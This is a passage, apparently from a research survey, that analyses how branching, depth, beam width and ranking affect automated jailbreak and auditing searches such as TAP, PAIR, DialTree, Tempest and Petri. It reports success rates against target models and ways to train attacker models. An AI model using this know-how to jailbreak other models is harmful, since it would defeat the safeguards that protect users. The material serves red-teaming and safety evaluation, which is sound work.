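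A fixed beam also makes the number of queries easy to plan. Jao and Lampinen contrast this approach with Monte Carlo versions of beam search, which rank a candidate by continuing the conversation several times and seeing how it ends. Those methods can explore promising branches more, but they run largely in sequence and need extra queries for the trial continuations.

### Splitting a fixed number of queries

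Very different trees can use the same number of queries. TAP's settings allow 340, as does a tree with b = 20, w = 2 and d = 9, or a single round of 340 candidates. Which of these is most likely to succeed depends on how the candidates' chances of success are related. The simple models below illustrate this with invented numbers.

#### Equal and independent chances

If every candidate has the same chance p of success, and no result affects any other, the chance that at least one of N candidates succeeds is:

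1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Only N appears in the formula, so the shape of the tree makes no difference. With p = 1%, twelve queries give an 11.4% chance of success whether they form one round of twelve, three rounds of four or a chain of twelve. With 340 queries the chance is 97%.

If the search stops at its first success, the same assumptions give an average of (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)/p queries. For p = 1% and a limit of N = 340 queries, the average is 97. An average far below the maximum is therefore normal even without a relevance filter.

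The formula assumes that all goals are equally hard. Suppose instead that half the goals have p = 2% and the other half can never succeed. The average chance per query is still 1%, and twelve queries succeed on 10.8% of goals, almost the same as before. But 340 queries succeed on only 50% of goals, not the 97% that the formula gives. A tester who extrapolates from a short trial run could therefore greatly overestimate the benefit of a larger budget.

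#### Siblings that fail together

Candidates from the same parent are rarely independent. For the recipe assistant that must give quantities in grams, four candidates from one pancake request might differ only in the filling. If the assistant refuses to use cups for blueberry pancakes, it will probably refuse for banana pancakes too.

Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two siblings, where 0 means that they are independent and 1 that they always succeed or fail together. A rule from survey statistics converts n related results into a smaller number of independent ones:

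effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, four siblings are worth 1.6 independent candidates and forty are worth 1.95. The effective number stays below 1/ρ, here 2, however many siblings the search adds.

The rule favours spreading queries across parents. If children of different parents are independent, twelve candidates at ρ = 0.5 have the following values:

| Parents | Children of each | Effective number |
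|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 4 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 2 | 8.0 |
| 12 | 1 | 12.0 |

A search that starts from one root has to create those parents first, so it can't begin on the bottom row. Different branches also aren't fully independent, because they share a goal, an attacker model and a target model. After several rounds of pruning, the surviving nodes may all descend from one early candidate, and their children may then be almost as similar as siblings.

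The rule is also a rough guide to the chance of finding at least one success, because statisticians designed it to measure the precision of an average. For twelve siblings with p = 1% and ρ = 0.5, putting the effective number into the earlier formula gives a 1.8% chance. But if the siblings all succeed or all fail together half the time and are independent the other half, the correlation is still 0.5 and the chance is 6.2%. Both figures are well below the 11.4% for independent candidates, so repetition lowers the chance in both cases, but the correlation alone doesn't determine by how much.

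#### Chances that change from round to round

In both models, a candidate in round ten is no more likely to succeed than one in round one, so there is no reason to search deeper. Depth helps only if refining candidates raises their chance of success.

Suppose a tester splits twelve queries into three rounds of four. If each candidate's chance of success is 1% in round one, 2% in round two and 4% in round three, the search succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.98⁴ × 0.96⁴, or 24.7%. If the chance instead halves each round, from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25%, the search succeeds with probability 6.8%. In that case, sending all twelve queries in round one would be better, at 11.4%.

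A deeper tree makes both effects larger. In the table below, a rising chance doubles each round until it reaches 4%, and a falling chance halves each round.

| Twelve queries as | Rising chance | Constant chance | Falling chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round of 12 | 11.4% | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| 3 rounds of 4 | 24.7% | 11.4% | 6.8% |
| 12 rounds of 1 | 35.5% | 11.4% | 2.0% |

The chance that a candidate succeeds may well fall with depth. The attacker model may drift off the goal or keep rewording an idea that can't work, and in a conversation an early refusal stays in the target model's context. Before adding depth, a tester could check whether candidates in later rounds succeed more often than those in the first. This comparison can mislead, because the goals still running in round eight are the ones for which rounds one to seven failed. The success rate per query can therefore fall over the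 rounds even if refinement helps on every goal.

The chain of single candidates looks best in the table when the chance is rising, but the table was calculated as if the chance rises equally fast in every shape of tree. In practice, part of the rise comes from choosing the best of several children, which a chain can't do because it has only one child per round. Suppose the search keeps one node per round and each child has a one in four chance of being a real improvement on its parent. With one child, the search improves in 25% of rounds. With four children, it can improve in 68% of rounds, and with eight, in 90%. Going from four to eight doubles the work in each round for a much smaller gain than going from one to four.

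Those figures hold only if the judge correctly identifies the improved child. If the judge's scores are no better than chance, the search keeps an improvement in 25% of rounds, no matter how many children it generates.

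## What happens to the success rate when branching and depth are changed?

In the budget models, a deeper tree helps only if refinement raises a candidate's chance of success, and extra siblings help only if they differ from one another. Experiments are needed to tell whether either condition holds for real models. Few researchers have changed a search setting and measured the effect, and those who did usually changed something else too.

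### Removing branching or the relevance filter from TAP

Mehrotra and colleagues ran TAP and two reduced versions of it on 50 harmful requests, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target model. One version set b = 1, so that each node had a single child, and the other kept b = 4 but switched off the relevance filter. Because a single chain sends far fewer queries than a tree, they ran the b = 1 version 40 times per request and counted a request as a success if any run succeeded. They also reported results on the same requests and target model for PAIR, which covers the remaining combination of no branching and no filter.

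| Version | b | Relevance filter | Successful goals | Mean queries per goal | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 4 | on | 42 of 50 (84%) | 22.5 | 27 |
| TAP without the filter | 4 | off | 36 of 50 (72%) | 55.4 | 77 |
| TAP without branching | 1 | on | 24 of 50 (48%) | 33.1 | 69 |
| PAIR | 1 | off | 22 of 50 (44%) | 47.1 | 107 |

Branching is associated with a success rate 36 percentage points higher with the filter on and 28 points higher with it off. Chance is unlikely to explain these gains. With 50 goals per version, the 95% range for the 36-point difference is roughly 19 to 53 points.

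The filter's effect on success is less certain. The gap between 84% and 72% is six goals, and the same calculation gives a range from 28 points in the filter's favour to 4 points against it. A real effect is plausible, because off-goal prompts can take places in the beam from relevant ones. Among the unbranched versions, which have no beam to fill, the one with the filter succeeded on only two more goals than the one without it.

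The query average for the version without the filter is also hard to reconcile with the stated settings. Because this version deletes no prompts before they reach the target model, every failed search should send the full 340 queries. The 14 failures alone would then bring the average over all 50 goals to 95, but the published average is 55.4. Perhaps the attacker model often wrote output that the program could not use, which would have left fewer prompts to send. The query counts are therefore less reliable than their reported precision implies.

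#### What else changed when b became 1

Setting b = 1 removes selection as well as branching, because top-w pruning has no alternatives to choose between. The full version generates several candidates and builds on the best ones, so the 36-point gap measures the combined effect of branching and selection. A version with four children per node and randomly chosen survivors would have separated the two effects.

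The relevance filter also harms a chain much more than a tree, because deleting a chain's only candidate leaves nothing to expand, while a tree that loses one of four siblings can continue with the other three. If each candidate independently has a one in two chance of being off-goal, the filter has a one in sixteen chance of deleting all four siblings, but a one in two chance of ending a chain at each step.

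Judging by the query counts, this probably happened often. The b = 1 version failed on 26 goals, each of which had 40 runs of up to ten rounds. Even if all the queries had gone to these failed goals, they would have averaged only 64 each, or about 1.6 per run. Most of these runs must have ended after a query or two, so the version without branching also had very little depth in practice.

The 40 runs also had little variety, because each started from the same empty history, which in PAIR had led to nearly identical opening strategies. Forty such openings are much like forty siblings of one root, which at a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about two independent attempts. The tree may have done better because it developed a few openings further, in which case its later rounds contributed as much to its success as its branching did.

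#### One target model

The only target model in this experiment was GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, which happened to be one where a better search could raise the success rate a lot. TAP's success rate against it was 40 percentage points higher than PAIR's. The difference was only 4 points on two other target models. PAIR already succeeded on 94% of goals against Vicuna-13B, which left little room for improvement, while TAP itself succeeded on only 4% against Llama-2-7B.

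Recent models may be closer to the second case. Against Fable 5.1, Franco's tree search succeeded on fewer than one goal in ten, barely better than a single rewording without feedback. Changing b could have made a 36-point difference there only if it led to success on goals that the whole search had missed.

Mehrotra and colleagues did not vary the width or the depth. Their experiment is good evidence that their tree beat their chains on GPT-4 Turbo, but it doesn't show whether a width of 5 or a depth of 4 would have done as well.

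### PAIR's preference for short chains

According to Mehrotra and colleagues, PAIR's designers recommended spending a fixed query budget on many chains of three queries rather than a few long ones. In Mehrotra and colleagues' own runs against Llama-2-7B, PAIR never succeeded and averaged exactly 60 queries per goal, which is consistent with twenty chains of three. The same budget would allow six chains of ten.

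One reason to expect long chains to do badly is that their prompts drift off the goal. Suppose, for example, that half of all opening prompts are off-goal, that an on-goal prompt is followed by an off-goal one half the time, and that an off-goal prompt is followed by another off-goal one three quarters of the time. The share of on-goal prompts then falls from 50% in round one to 37.5% in round two and 34% in round three, and approaches a third in later rounds.

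| 60 queries as | On-goal prompts expected |
|---|---|
| 20 chains of 3 | 24 |
| 6 chains of 10 | 21 |

With these invented numbers, drift wastes only three more queries in the long chains than in the short ones. If short chains had a substantial advantage, drift probably wasn't the only reason. An attacker model that reads its own history may keep reworking an idea that can't succeed. A new chain might start with a different idea, though the openings were so alike that the chance of this can't have been large. So the preference for restarting suggests that a fourth or fifth refinement in the same chain was worth even less than another similar opening.

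This advice doesn't transfer directly to a pruned tree. PAIR limits wasted effort only by capping chain length, whereas TAP also prunes candidates that drift off topic or score badly. TAP's later rounds therefore start from better candidates than the later rounds of a chain, and may be worth running.

A direct test would need few queries. A TAP search with b = 4 and w = 10 that stopped after three rounds would send at most 4 + 16 + 40 = 60 queries, the same number as PAIR's twenty chains of three. Comparing this search with PAIR would show what branching and pruning add at equal depth and query budget. Comparing it with the ten-round TAP search would show what depth adds.

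### Trees that train an attacker model

*Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (DialTree) reports the widest set of tests, but it uses trees only to train the attacker model. During testing, the trained attacker holds one unbranched conversation of up to five turns for each goal, so a "branching factor of 4" in these results refers to the attacker's training.

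In the first of two training stages, the designers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 397 red-teaming conversations. This made it less likely to refuse the task and taught it to write in a fixed format, with reasoning followed by the next user turn.

They trained the attacker by reinforcement learning against an even smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, on 500 goals. For each goal, the attacker grew a tree with four new turns per node and at most five turns per conversation. A conversation earned a reward of 1 if a safety classifier found any reply in it harmful, and 0 otherwise. The training rule compared each reward with the average for up to 32 conversations about the same goal. It made the attacker more likely to write turns from conversations that scored above that average and less likely to write turns from those that scored below it.

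DialTree pruned turns that were in the wrong format or that a second classifier judged to be off the goal. If more than 32 nodes remained at one turn, it kept 32 of them at random. It never ranked nodes by score, so its results can't show whether top-w pruning, which keeps the highest-scoring nodes, helps.

The tests used 200 goals that had not appeared in training, and most of the target models were new to the attacker. GPT-4o rated each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success.

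#### What the tree and the filters each added

To find out which parts mattered, the designers trained more attackers, each with one part removed, using a smaller setup with 200 training goals and b = 2. The table gives success rates against three open target models.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 51.0% | 58.0% | 50.5% | 53.2% |
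| Tree, no format check or relevance filter | 47.0% | 69.5% | 37.0% | 51.2% |
| Tree, no format check | 62.5% | 75.5% | 58.5% | 65.5% |
| Tree, no relevance filter | 61.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% | 69.3% |
| Unbranched conversations, with both checks | 59.0% | 81.0% | 59.0% | 66.3% |
| Tree, with both checks | 71.5% | 86.5% | 70.5% | 76.2% |

Reinforcement learning on unbranched conversations raised the average success rate from 53.2% to 66.3%, and using a tree raised it by a further 9.8 points. Removing both checks lowered it by 25 points, to about its level before reinforcement learning.

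In TAP, by contrast, removing branching lowered the success rate by 36 points, while removing the filter lowered it by 12. The difference makes sense because a bad branch in a search wastes queries and may take up a place in the beam, but in training the attacker also learns from it.

The format check matters because of a problem specific to training. During reinforcement learning, the share of badly formatted output grew from almost nothing to more than 70% before the designers added a safeguard. The attacker was penalised for whole failed conversations, including the correctly formatted parts, so it unlearned the format. This doesn't happen in a search with a fixed attacker model, so the 10.7 points lost without the format check have no counterpart in TAP. The 6.8 points lost without the relevance filter are a better match for TAP's 12-point loss.

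The 9.8-point difference could be partly luck if each row of the table comes from one training run, as it appears to. The designers repeated their training five times with different random seeds and tested each attacker on several models, including five commercial ones. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 3.0 points on GPT-4.1 mini to 10.8 on Grok 4.

The tree-trained attacker also did better than the chain-trained one on nine of ten target models and tied on the other. These results are weaker evidence than they appear because all ten comparisons involve the same two attackers. A lucky training run for the tree-trained attacker would have raised its scores on every target model.

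#### Branching factors from 1 to 8

The designers also trained attackers with branching factors of 1, 2, 4 and 8. They report that success rose steadily as the branching factor increased from 1 to 2 to 4. They also used Self-BLEU to measure how varied the conversations were over the first 100 training steps.

BLEU, a metric developed to grade machine translation, scores a text by how many short runs of words it shares with a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each text in a set against all the others and averages the results. A set of near-copies scores close to 1 and one with no shared phrases scores close to 0, so a lower score means a more varied set.

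| Branching factor in training | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.554 |
| 2 | 0.221 |
| 4 | 0.160 |
| 8 | 0.269 |

Variety increased up to four branches and then fell, because at eight the attacker began producing conversations with similar content. The sibling argument predicts this, since asking for more turns from one history mostly yields rewordings.

Self-BLEU only compares wording, though. It would correctly score "Confirm that 17 × 6 is 112" and "Please confirm that 17 × 6 is 112" as near-copies. But if the same request were reworded as a question about a ticket bill, it would score as quite different, although it tests the same weakness in the maths tutor. A set of prompts can therefore have a low score and still find only a narrow set of failures.

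As the number of branches rose from one to four, the attacker's variety in training and its success rate in testing both increased. The DialTree paper interprets this as a sign that a more varied attacker finds more weaknesses. That may be true, but the evidence is three data points, and more branches also gave the attacker more conversations to learn from.

The amount of extra material could be large, because the designers did not replace conversations that the checks removed. If the checks delete a quarter of the new turns in every round, a tree with b = 2 grows by a factor of 1.5 per turn and has about eight conversations after five turns. With b = 4, it grows by a factor of 3 per turn and fills all 32 places. The designers found that increasing the number of conversations per goal from 8 to 32 by itself raised success on Mistral-7B from 71.5% to 86.5%.

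Two of their results allow a rough check on the effect of going from two branches to four. Both attackers were trained on 500 goals with five turns and up to 32 conversations per goal, one with b = 2 and the other with b = 4.

| Target model | b = 2 | b = 4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5% | 81.5% | 13 points |
| Mistral-7B | 83.5% | 85% | 1.5 points |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 86% | 35 points |

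The effects go in the direction the designers describe, but their sizes vary too much to be useful. The 51% on GPT-4o looks like a poor run, since an attacker trained with b = 2 on only 200 of these goals reached 77.5%.

### Branching while the conversation is under way

In Tempest, Zhou and Arel's conversation search, the tree is part of the attack. The program ranks conversations by their total scores and drops any in which the target model has disclosed nothing. The search stops after five turns.

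Zhou and Arel tested it on 100 harmful requests. It succeeded on 100% of them against GPT-3.5 Turbo, 97% against GPT-4 and 92% against Llama-3.1-70B, using 44 to 52 queries on average. Against GPT-4, increasing the number of branches from one to five raised the success rate from 41% to 97%.

This is the largest effect of branching in any of these studies, but several things changed at once. Zhou and Arel call the number they varied both the "branching factor" and the number of active branches, so it could be b, w or both. Using a single branch also switches off Tempest's sharing of partial successes, because there are no other branches to share them with.

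The most important difference is the query budget. One branch of five turns sends at most five queries, while the full search averaged 48 against GPT-4, enough for nine separate five-turn conversations. If every goal were equally hard and each conversation had an independent 41% chance of success, at least one of the nine would succeed 99% of the time. Real goals differ in difficulty, so nine restarts would do worse than that, perhaps much worse. Still, the comparison shows only that the larger search found more successes, not that a tree makes better use of its queries than restarting does.

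An AI system called Zochi ran the experiments and wrote the paper, and human experts checked the code and results, so an outside test is especially useful. In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, Young (2025) applied the method to ten newer models from eight developers, the largest with about a trillion parameters. Young used the published code and the same 100 goals, with up to six branches and five turns.

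Six of the ten models failed on 96% to 100% of the goals, and the other four failed on 42% to 78%. Size did not predict which models would resist the attacks, but extended reasoning helped the one model that Young tested both with and without it. Kimi K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, failed on 97% of goals in its standard form and on 42% when it reasoned at length before answering.

Young's study confirms that the method works well beyond the three original target models. It doesn't show that branching is the reason, because the number of branches stayed the same throughout. The study also isn't an exact repetition, since Young used DeepSeek V3.1 as both attacker model and judge. Young describes the original attacker as GPT-4, whereas Zhou and Arel name an open Mixtral model.

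The two Kimi K2 results are relevant to whether the branching result generalizes to other target models. Turning on reasoning in Kimi K2 changed the success rate by 55 points, almost exactly as much as going from one branch to five did on GPT-4. For the six models near 100%, a wider search could have added almost nothing, and a much narrower one might have done as well. The settings could have made a visible difference only on the four more resistant models.

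### Refinement rounds and conversation turns

Depth refers to refinement in TAP and PAIR, but to conversation turns in DialTree and Tempest. Only DialTree varied the number of turns, training attackers with limits from one to seven. Success against all three target models rose up to five turns and dipped slightly at seven.

With the other settings fixed and no cap on queries, more depth can raise the success rate but can't lower it, as long as the search counts a success at any turn. A conversation that succeeds at turn four has succeeded whether the limit is five turns or seven. Likewise, in refinement, a TAP search with d = 10 keeps every success that the same search would have had by round three. The result above is therefore not a reason to stop a search at five turns.

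The dip at seven turns must therefore come from the training, or from chance. DialTree's designers suspect the reward, which is given once for a whole conversation. The longer the conversation, the harder it is to determine during training which turns earned the reward. The shape of the tree may also have contributed. With b = 2, a tree reaches 32 conversations at turn five and would have 128 at turn seven, so a seven-turn tree is the first in which the random cap discards many of them. A one-turn tree contains only two conversations, so if the designers grew one tree per goal, part of the rise from one turn to five came from having more conversations to learn from.

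Their test conversations show more directly how extra turns affect an attack. The share of conversations in which the target model gave a fully harmful reply rose from 26.1% at the first turn to 60% by the fourth, then levelled off. But the first-turn figure understates what an attacker trained to send a single message could achieve, because this attacker had learned to plan over several turns and often began with a harmless question.

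The two kinds of depth also fail in different ways. In a refinement search, only the attacker model has earlier refusals in its context, and it may keep returning to the same idea. At worst, an extra round wastes a query. In a conversation, the target model also has its earlier refusals in context and may repeat them, so an extra turn can make later turns less likely to work.

Restarting can help in both cases. In PAIR, a new chain clears the attacker model's history. In a conversation, restarting also clears the target model's history, so there is more reason to expect it to help. Without using a tree, DialTree's trained attacker succeeded on 85.1% of goals with one conversation per goal, 98.6% with three and 99.5% with five, averaged over four target models. On Claude Sonnet 4, a more resistant model, going from one conversation to five raised the success rate from 71% to 96.5%, with at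 most 25 queries per goal.

The results on branching depend less on which kind of depth is in use. In both kinds of search, the attacker model writes several continuations of the same history, so with enough continuations, some will repeat each other. In DialTree, this began somewhere between four and eight continuations. The number could easily differ for another attacker model, or for the same one at a different sampling temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. To find it, a tester can ask the attacker model for eight continuations of one history and count how many are really different, which takes no queries to the target model.

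## How many branches should survive, and what should choose them?

After the target model answers a round of candidates, the search discards most of them. The beam width sets how many survive, and a ranking signal, usually the judge's score, determines which ones.

### The chance that a good branch survives

Suppose one path through the tree leads to a failure of the target model, and the selection rule keeps that path with probability 0.9 in each round of pruning. The path survives ten rounds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the search misses this failure about two times out of three.

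| Chance of surviving one round | 3 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

The risk is slightly smaller in a ten-round TAP search. Pruning by score starts in round two, and a success in round ten ends the search before that round's pruning, so the line has to survive eight prunings. If it has a 90% chance of surviving each one, it has a 43% chance of surviving all eight.

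Pruning is more likely to keep at least one line that leads to a failure if there are several such lines. If there are four, each with an independent 35% chance of surviving, at least one survives 82% of the time. A wider beam can keep more of them.

A wider beam does much less for any single line. In a full beam, w nodes produce b × w candidates and w of those survive, so the share that survives is 1/b at every width. Suppose one candidate in a round is better than the rest, and its score is on average one standard deviation above theirs, with normally distributed errors in all the scores. Its chance of surviving that round is then:

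| b | w | Candidates | Better candidate survives | Random candidate survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 55% | 25% |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 62% | 25% |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 83% | 50% |

Making the beam ten times as wide adds 7 percentage points, while halving the branching factor adds 21. But the attacker model then writes half as many candidates, so it is less likely to produce the better one. Width matters more in the early rounds. With b = 4 and w = 1, the search discards three of its first four candidates, while a beam of ten keeps all four.

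### Why a wider beam can do worse

Researchers in machine translation had already found that widening a beam can make the results worse. A translation model builds a sentence piece by piece, and beam search looks for the sentence that the model gives the highest probability. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reports that a width of 200 gave worse translations than a width of 5, even though the wider search found sentences with higher probabilities. Some of these were copies of the untranslated sentence. Cleaning the training data and restricting the search greatly reduced the problem.

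*Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation* (2019) reports that Cohen and Beck (2019) found the same decline in image captioning and summarisation. It also cites Stahlberg and Byrne's finding that the most probable translations were considerably worse than the ones beam search found. The narrow beam worked partly because it missed sentences that the model scored too highly. Researchers came to call the decline with wider beams the "beam search curse". *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020) recounts that many blamed a bias in the models towards short sentences, while others blamed the models' design or training.

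A judge in red-teaming can have a similar bias. Suppose it gives a high score to any reply from the maths tutor that opens with "Yes", even when the next sentence corrects the sum. A round of four candidates may draw no such replies, but a round of forty will probably draw several, and the prompts that drew them will then displace better ones.

#### Random errors in the score

Even a judge with no consistent bias makes random errors, and in a larger pool more candidates can score too high by chance. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, worked out how large a pool can get before these errors cancel the benefit of searching. In their model, one of n candidates is correct, and its true quality is Δ higher than the others'. Every score has a random error with standard deviation σ.

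The highest of the n − 1 incorrect scores exceeds its true value by about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)) on average. The correct candidate gets no such bonus because there is only one of it. Dalal and colleagues count the search as useful while the bonus is smaller than Δ, which gives a maximum pool of:

n = 1 + exp( Δ² / 2σ² )

The limit grows quickly as the score improves. It is below three candidates when Δ equals σ, about eight when Δ is 2σ and about 91 when Δ is 3σ. For the limit to reach TAP's pool of 40, Δ would have to be at least 2.7σ.

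Dalal and colleagues tested the idea on 5,975 reasoning questions with three small open models, at widths from one to four. They ranked partial answers either by perplexity, which here measured how predictable the text was to the model that wrote it, or with a separate model trained to judge whether each step was correct.

| Change in accuracy from width 1 to width 4 | Ranked by perplexity | Ranked by the trained model |
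|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 0 points | +3.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.4 points | +6.2 points |
| Mistral-7B | −3.9 points | +8.9 points |

The contrast between the two columns is good evidence that a wider beam is worth having only with a good score. The evidence that a wider beam makes results worse is weaker. For Llama, the standard error was 1.3 points at width one and 3.4 at width four, so the 5.4-point fall could be chance.

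The formula is also stricter than it needs to be, because it requires the correct candidate to outscore every incorrect one. A beam of width w loses the correct candidate only if at least w others outscore it. In the earlier table, where Δ equalled σ, the better candidate survived 62% of the time in a pool of 40, although the formula allows fewer than three candidates. As long as Δ is above zero, ranking by score keeps the better candidate more often than a random draw does. Random errors can therefore explain why widening a beam stops helping. If ranking does worse than a random draw, the score probably has a consistent bias, like the translation models' preference for copies.

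#### What is different in red-teaming

A translation program returns only one sentence, so if it overrates a sentence, it returns that one instead of a better one. In red-teaming, the target model answers every candidate, and any success counts. An overrated candidate uses up queries and a place in the beam, but it can't displace a success the search has already found.

A wider beam can miss a success that a narrower one would have found. Suppose candidate X scores 6 and candidate Y scores 5. With w = 1, the search keeps only X, whose best child scores 4 and leads to a success one round later. With w = 2, the search also keeps Y. If two of Y's children score 7, they take both places, and X's child is pruned before it can lead to the success. *Beam Search* (2022) proposes a version in which widening the beam never makes the result worse, so users can choose the largest width their computers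 can handle.

Red-teaming scores are noisy because the judge may score the same reply differently each time and the target model may answer the same prompt differently. Mehrotra and colleagues made the target models' replies nearly repeatable by setting the sampling temperature to zero where they could. Even an accurate score of the current reply may not predict well what the branch will produce later.

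### Petri leaves the choice to the attacker model

An attacker model can also choose which branch to follow. The main example is Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a first test on 14 models with 111 seed instructions, which are short descriptions of scenarios to explore. According to Anthropic's overview of the tool, the attacker model, called the auditor, can write messages, invent tools and simulate their results, set the target model's system prompt, or roll the conversation back to an earlier turn. A judge then scores the transcript.

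Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool is now a collaboration between Meridian Labs and the red team of the UK AI Security Institute and includes more than 170 seeds.

This is a depth-first search, so the auditor can spend many turns on one promising branch without also exploring others. But it doesn't routinely compare several possible next turns, and if it gives up on a branch too late, it wastes the extra turns.

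Rollback also leaves an audit with several branches, so a tester has to decide which to score. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), which measures how realistic audits look to the target model, avoids this problem by removing rollback and restart from Petri. It also excludes seeds that need several branches and replaces seed instructions for the auditor to retry after a refusal with instructions to persist.

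### Ranking conversations by their future

Jao and Lampinen replaced the auditor's rollback decisions with a beam search and tested several ways of ranking the branches. Their own proposal ranks a conversation by its value, which is the judge's score now plus the scores expected later, with later scores counting for less:

V(s) = r(s) + γ × E[ V(s′) ]

Here s is the conversation so far, and r(s) is the judge's score, from 0 to 1, for its latest turn. The conversation s′ has one more turn, and E means the average over the turns the auditor might write and the replies the target model might give. Jao and Lampinen set the discount γ to 0.9.

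For a conversation with no branches, the formula becomes Vₜ = rₜ + 0.9 × Vₜ₊₁. Take a three-turn conversation with the recipe assistant that should use grams. The first reply keeps to grams and scores 0, the second mentions a cup in passing and scores 0.2, and the third gives the whole recipe in cups and scores 1. Working backwards:

- V₃ = 1
- V₂ = 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1
- V₁ = 0 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99

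The first turn has almost the same value as the third, although its own score is 0. A search that ranked by current score would probably have dropped it.

Where a past conversation branched, the children's values can be combined by taking their mean or their maximum. The mean estimates how well the auditor will do on average from that point, while the maximum estimates how well it will do if it finds the best next turn. If a node scores 0 and its two children have values of 0.2 and 1, its value is 0.54 using the mean and 0.9 using the maximum.

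#### Reading the value from inside the target model

The formula needs future scores, which a search doesn't have when it chooses its survivors. Jao and Lampinen therefore trained a predictor on past audits, for which they could calculate every node's value. It uses the target model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally for each token it reads or writes. They averaged the activations at one layer over the latest turn to get a list of numbers h, and predicted the value as a weighted sum:

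predicted value = c · h

Jao and Lampinen chose the weights c to minimise the squared error on the past audits. Such a weighted sum is called a linear probe, and they call theirs a Value Probe. They trained a separate probe for each behaviour and each size of target model. The probe adds almost no computation during a search, because the target model has already computed the activations to reply.

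### What the Value Probes study found

Jao and Lampinen compared five methods for auditing three sizes of Gemma 3, an open model family from Google, with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They tested for 18 behaviours, including sycophancy, blackmail and disregard for animal welfare. They ran each method ten times for every behaviour and model size, for a total of 2,700 audits, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor throughout.

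One method was standard Petri, with the same token budget as the beam searches. The other four were beam searches with w = 4, b = 2 and 12 turns, which differed only in how they chose the four survivors from each round's eight candidates. One chose at random, and two used Value Probes, each with a different version of the formula. The last used Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge, asking it three times per candidate how likely the behaviour was in the coming turns and taking the median answer.

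After each audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored every turn from 0 to 1, and the highest score became the audit's result. The table gives the average of these results, so 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of audits succeeded.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Beam search, random survivors | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Beam search, mean-value probe | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
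| Beam search, maximum-value probe | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Beam search, Opus 4.8 judge | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

#### Random survivors already beat Petri

Beam search with random survivors scored higher than Petri by 0.24 on the smallest model and by 0.15 on each of the other two. The 95% margins of error were ±0.10 or ±0.11, and beam search scored higher on 14 or 15 of the 18 behaviours at each model size. These gains account for roughly two thirds of the probes' total gain over Petri.

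Jao and Lampinen attribute this part of the gain to breadth and to re-scoring siblings in each round. But the random version selects survivors without using scores, so re-scoring can't have helped it. Breadth is the more likely cause, although the two programs differ in other ways, and the auditor in Petri has more decisions to make.

With b = 2, random selection keeps half the candidates at each pruning, so a particular line has a 1 in 2,048 chance of surviving the eleven prunings between the first turn and the twelfth. Random selection could reach such high scores on these target models only if many lines led to them or if the high scores came early. It would probably do much worse on a target model that fails along only a few lines.

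The measure may also favour beam search, because a peak is the highest of many scores. If the judge makes random errors, the highest of 96 scores will tend to be more inflated than the highest of 40. Jao and Lampinen matched the token budgets, but not the number of replies the judge scored.

A useful addition would be eight separate 12-turn conversations with no branching or pruning. They would also use 96 replies, so comparing them with the random version would show whether branching helps or whether several fresh attempts are enough.

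#### What ranking added

Ranking branches by either probe raised the peak score by 0.06 to 0.10 over random selection, and the margins of error excluded zero at every model size. Ranking by the Opus 4.8 judge also helped on the two smaller models, but on the largest it added only 0.04 ± 0.07, so it may have been no better than chance there.

The probes and the judge otherwise had similar average scores, never differing by more than 0.05. The judge scored 0.05 higher than the mean-value probe on the smallest model and 0.05 lower on the largest. But the judge required 288 extra calls per audit, three for each of the 96 replies, while the probes required none.

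Training the probes before the search begins requires a collection of audits with a judge's score on every turn. This is harder with a well-behaved target model, which rarely shows the behaviour and so provides few high scores for training. Jao and Lampinen got around this by using audits of the 4B model. They fed those conversations to each larger model, recorded its activations, and trained the probe to predict the scores that the 4B model's replies had received.

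On the 12B and 27B models, probes trained this way did as well as probes trained on the model's own audits. On Gemma 4 31B, a newer model whose conversations were not used in training, they averaged 0.79, compared with 0.68 when survivors were chosen at random, and scored higher on 15 of the 18 behaviours. Opus 4.8 scored that test instead of Sonnet 4.6, which makes it less likely that the probes had only learned what one judge scores highly.

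The mean and maximum versions of the formula gave nearly the same results, except on the 4B model, where the maximum did better by 0.04. With only two children per node, the mean and the maximum are usually close, but a larger branching factor would separate them.

#### How far the results extend

All the target models were from the Gemma family, and all the beam searches used the same width, branching factor and depth. The study therefore shows that this tree beat Petri and that ranking helped it, but not whether four survivors are better than two or eight. Jao and Lampinen also tried only one discount and one way of averaging the activations.

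A probe needs access to the target model's activations, so it can help developers testing their own models or anyone testing an open-weight model, but not outside testers who can only send prompts to a commercial model.

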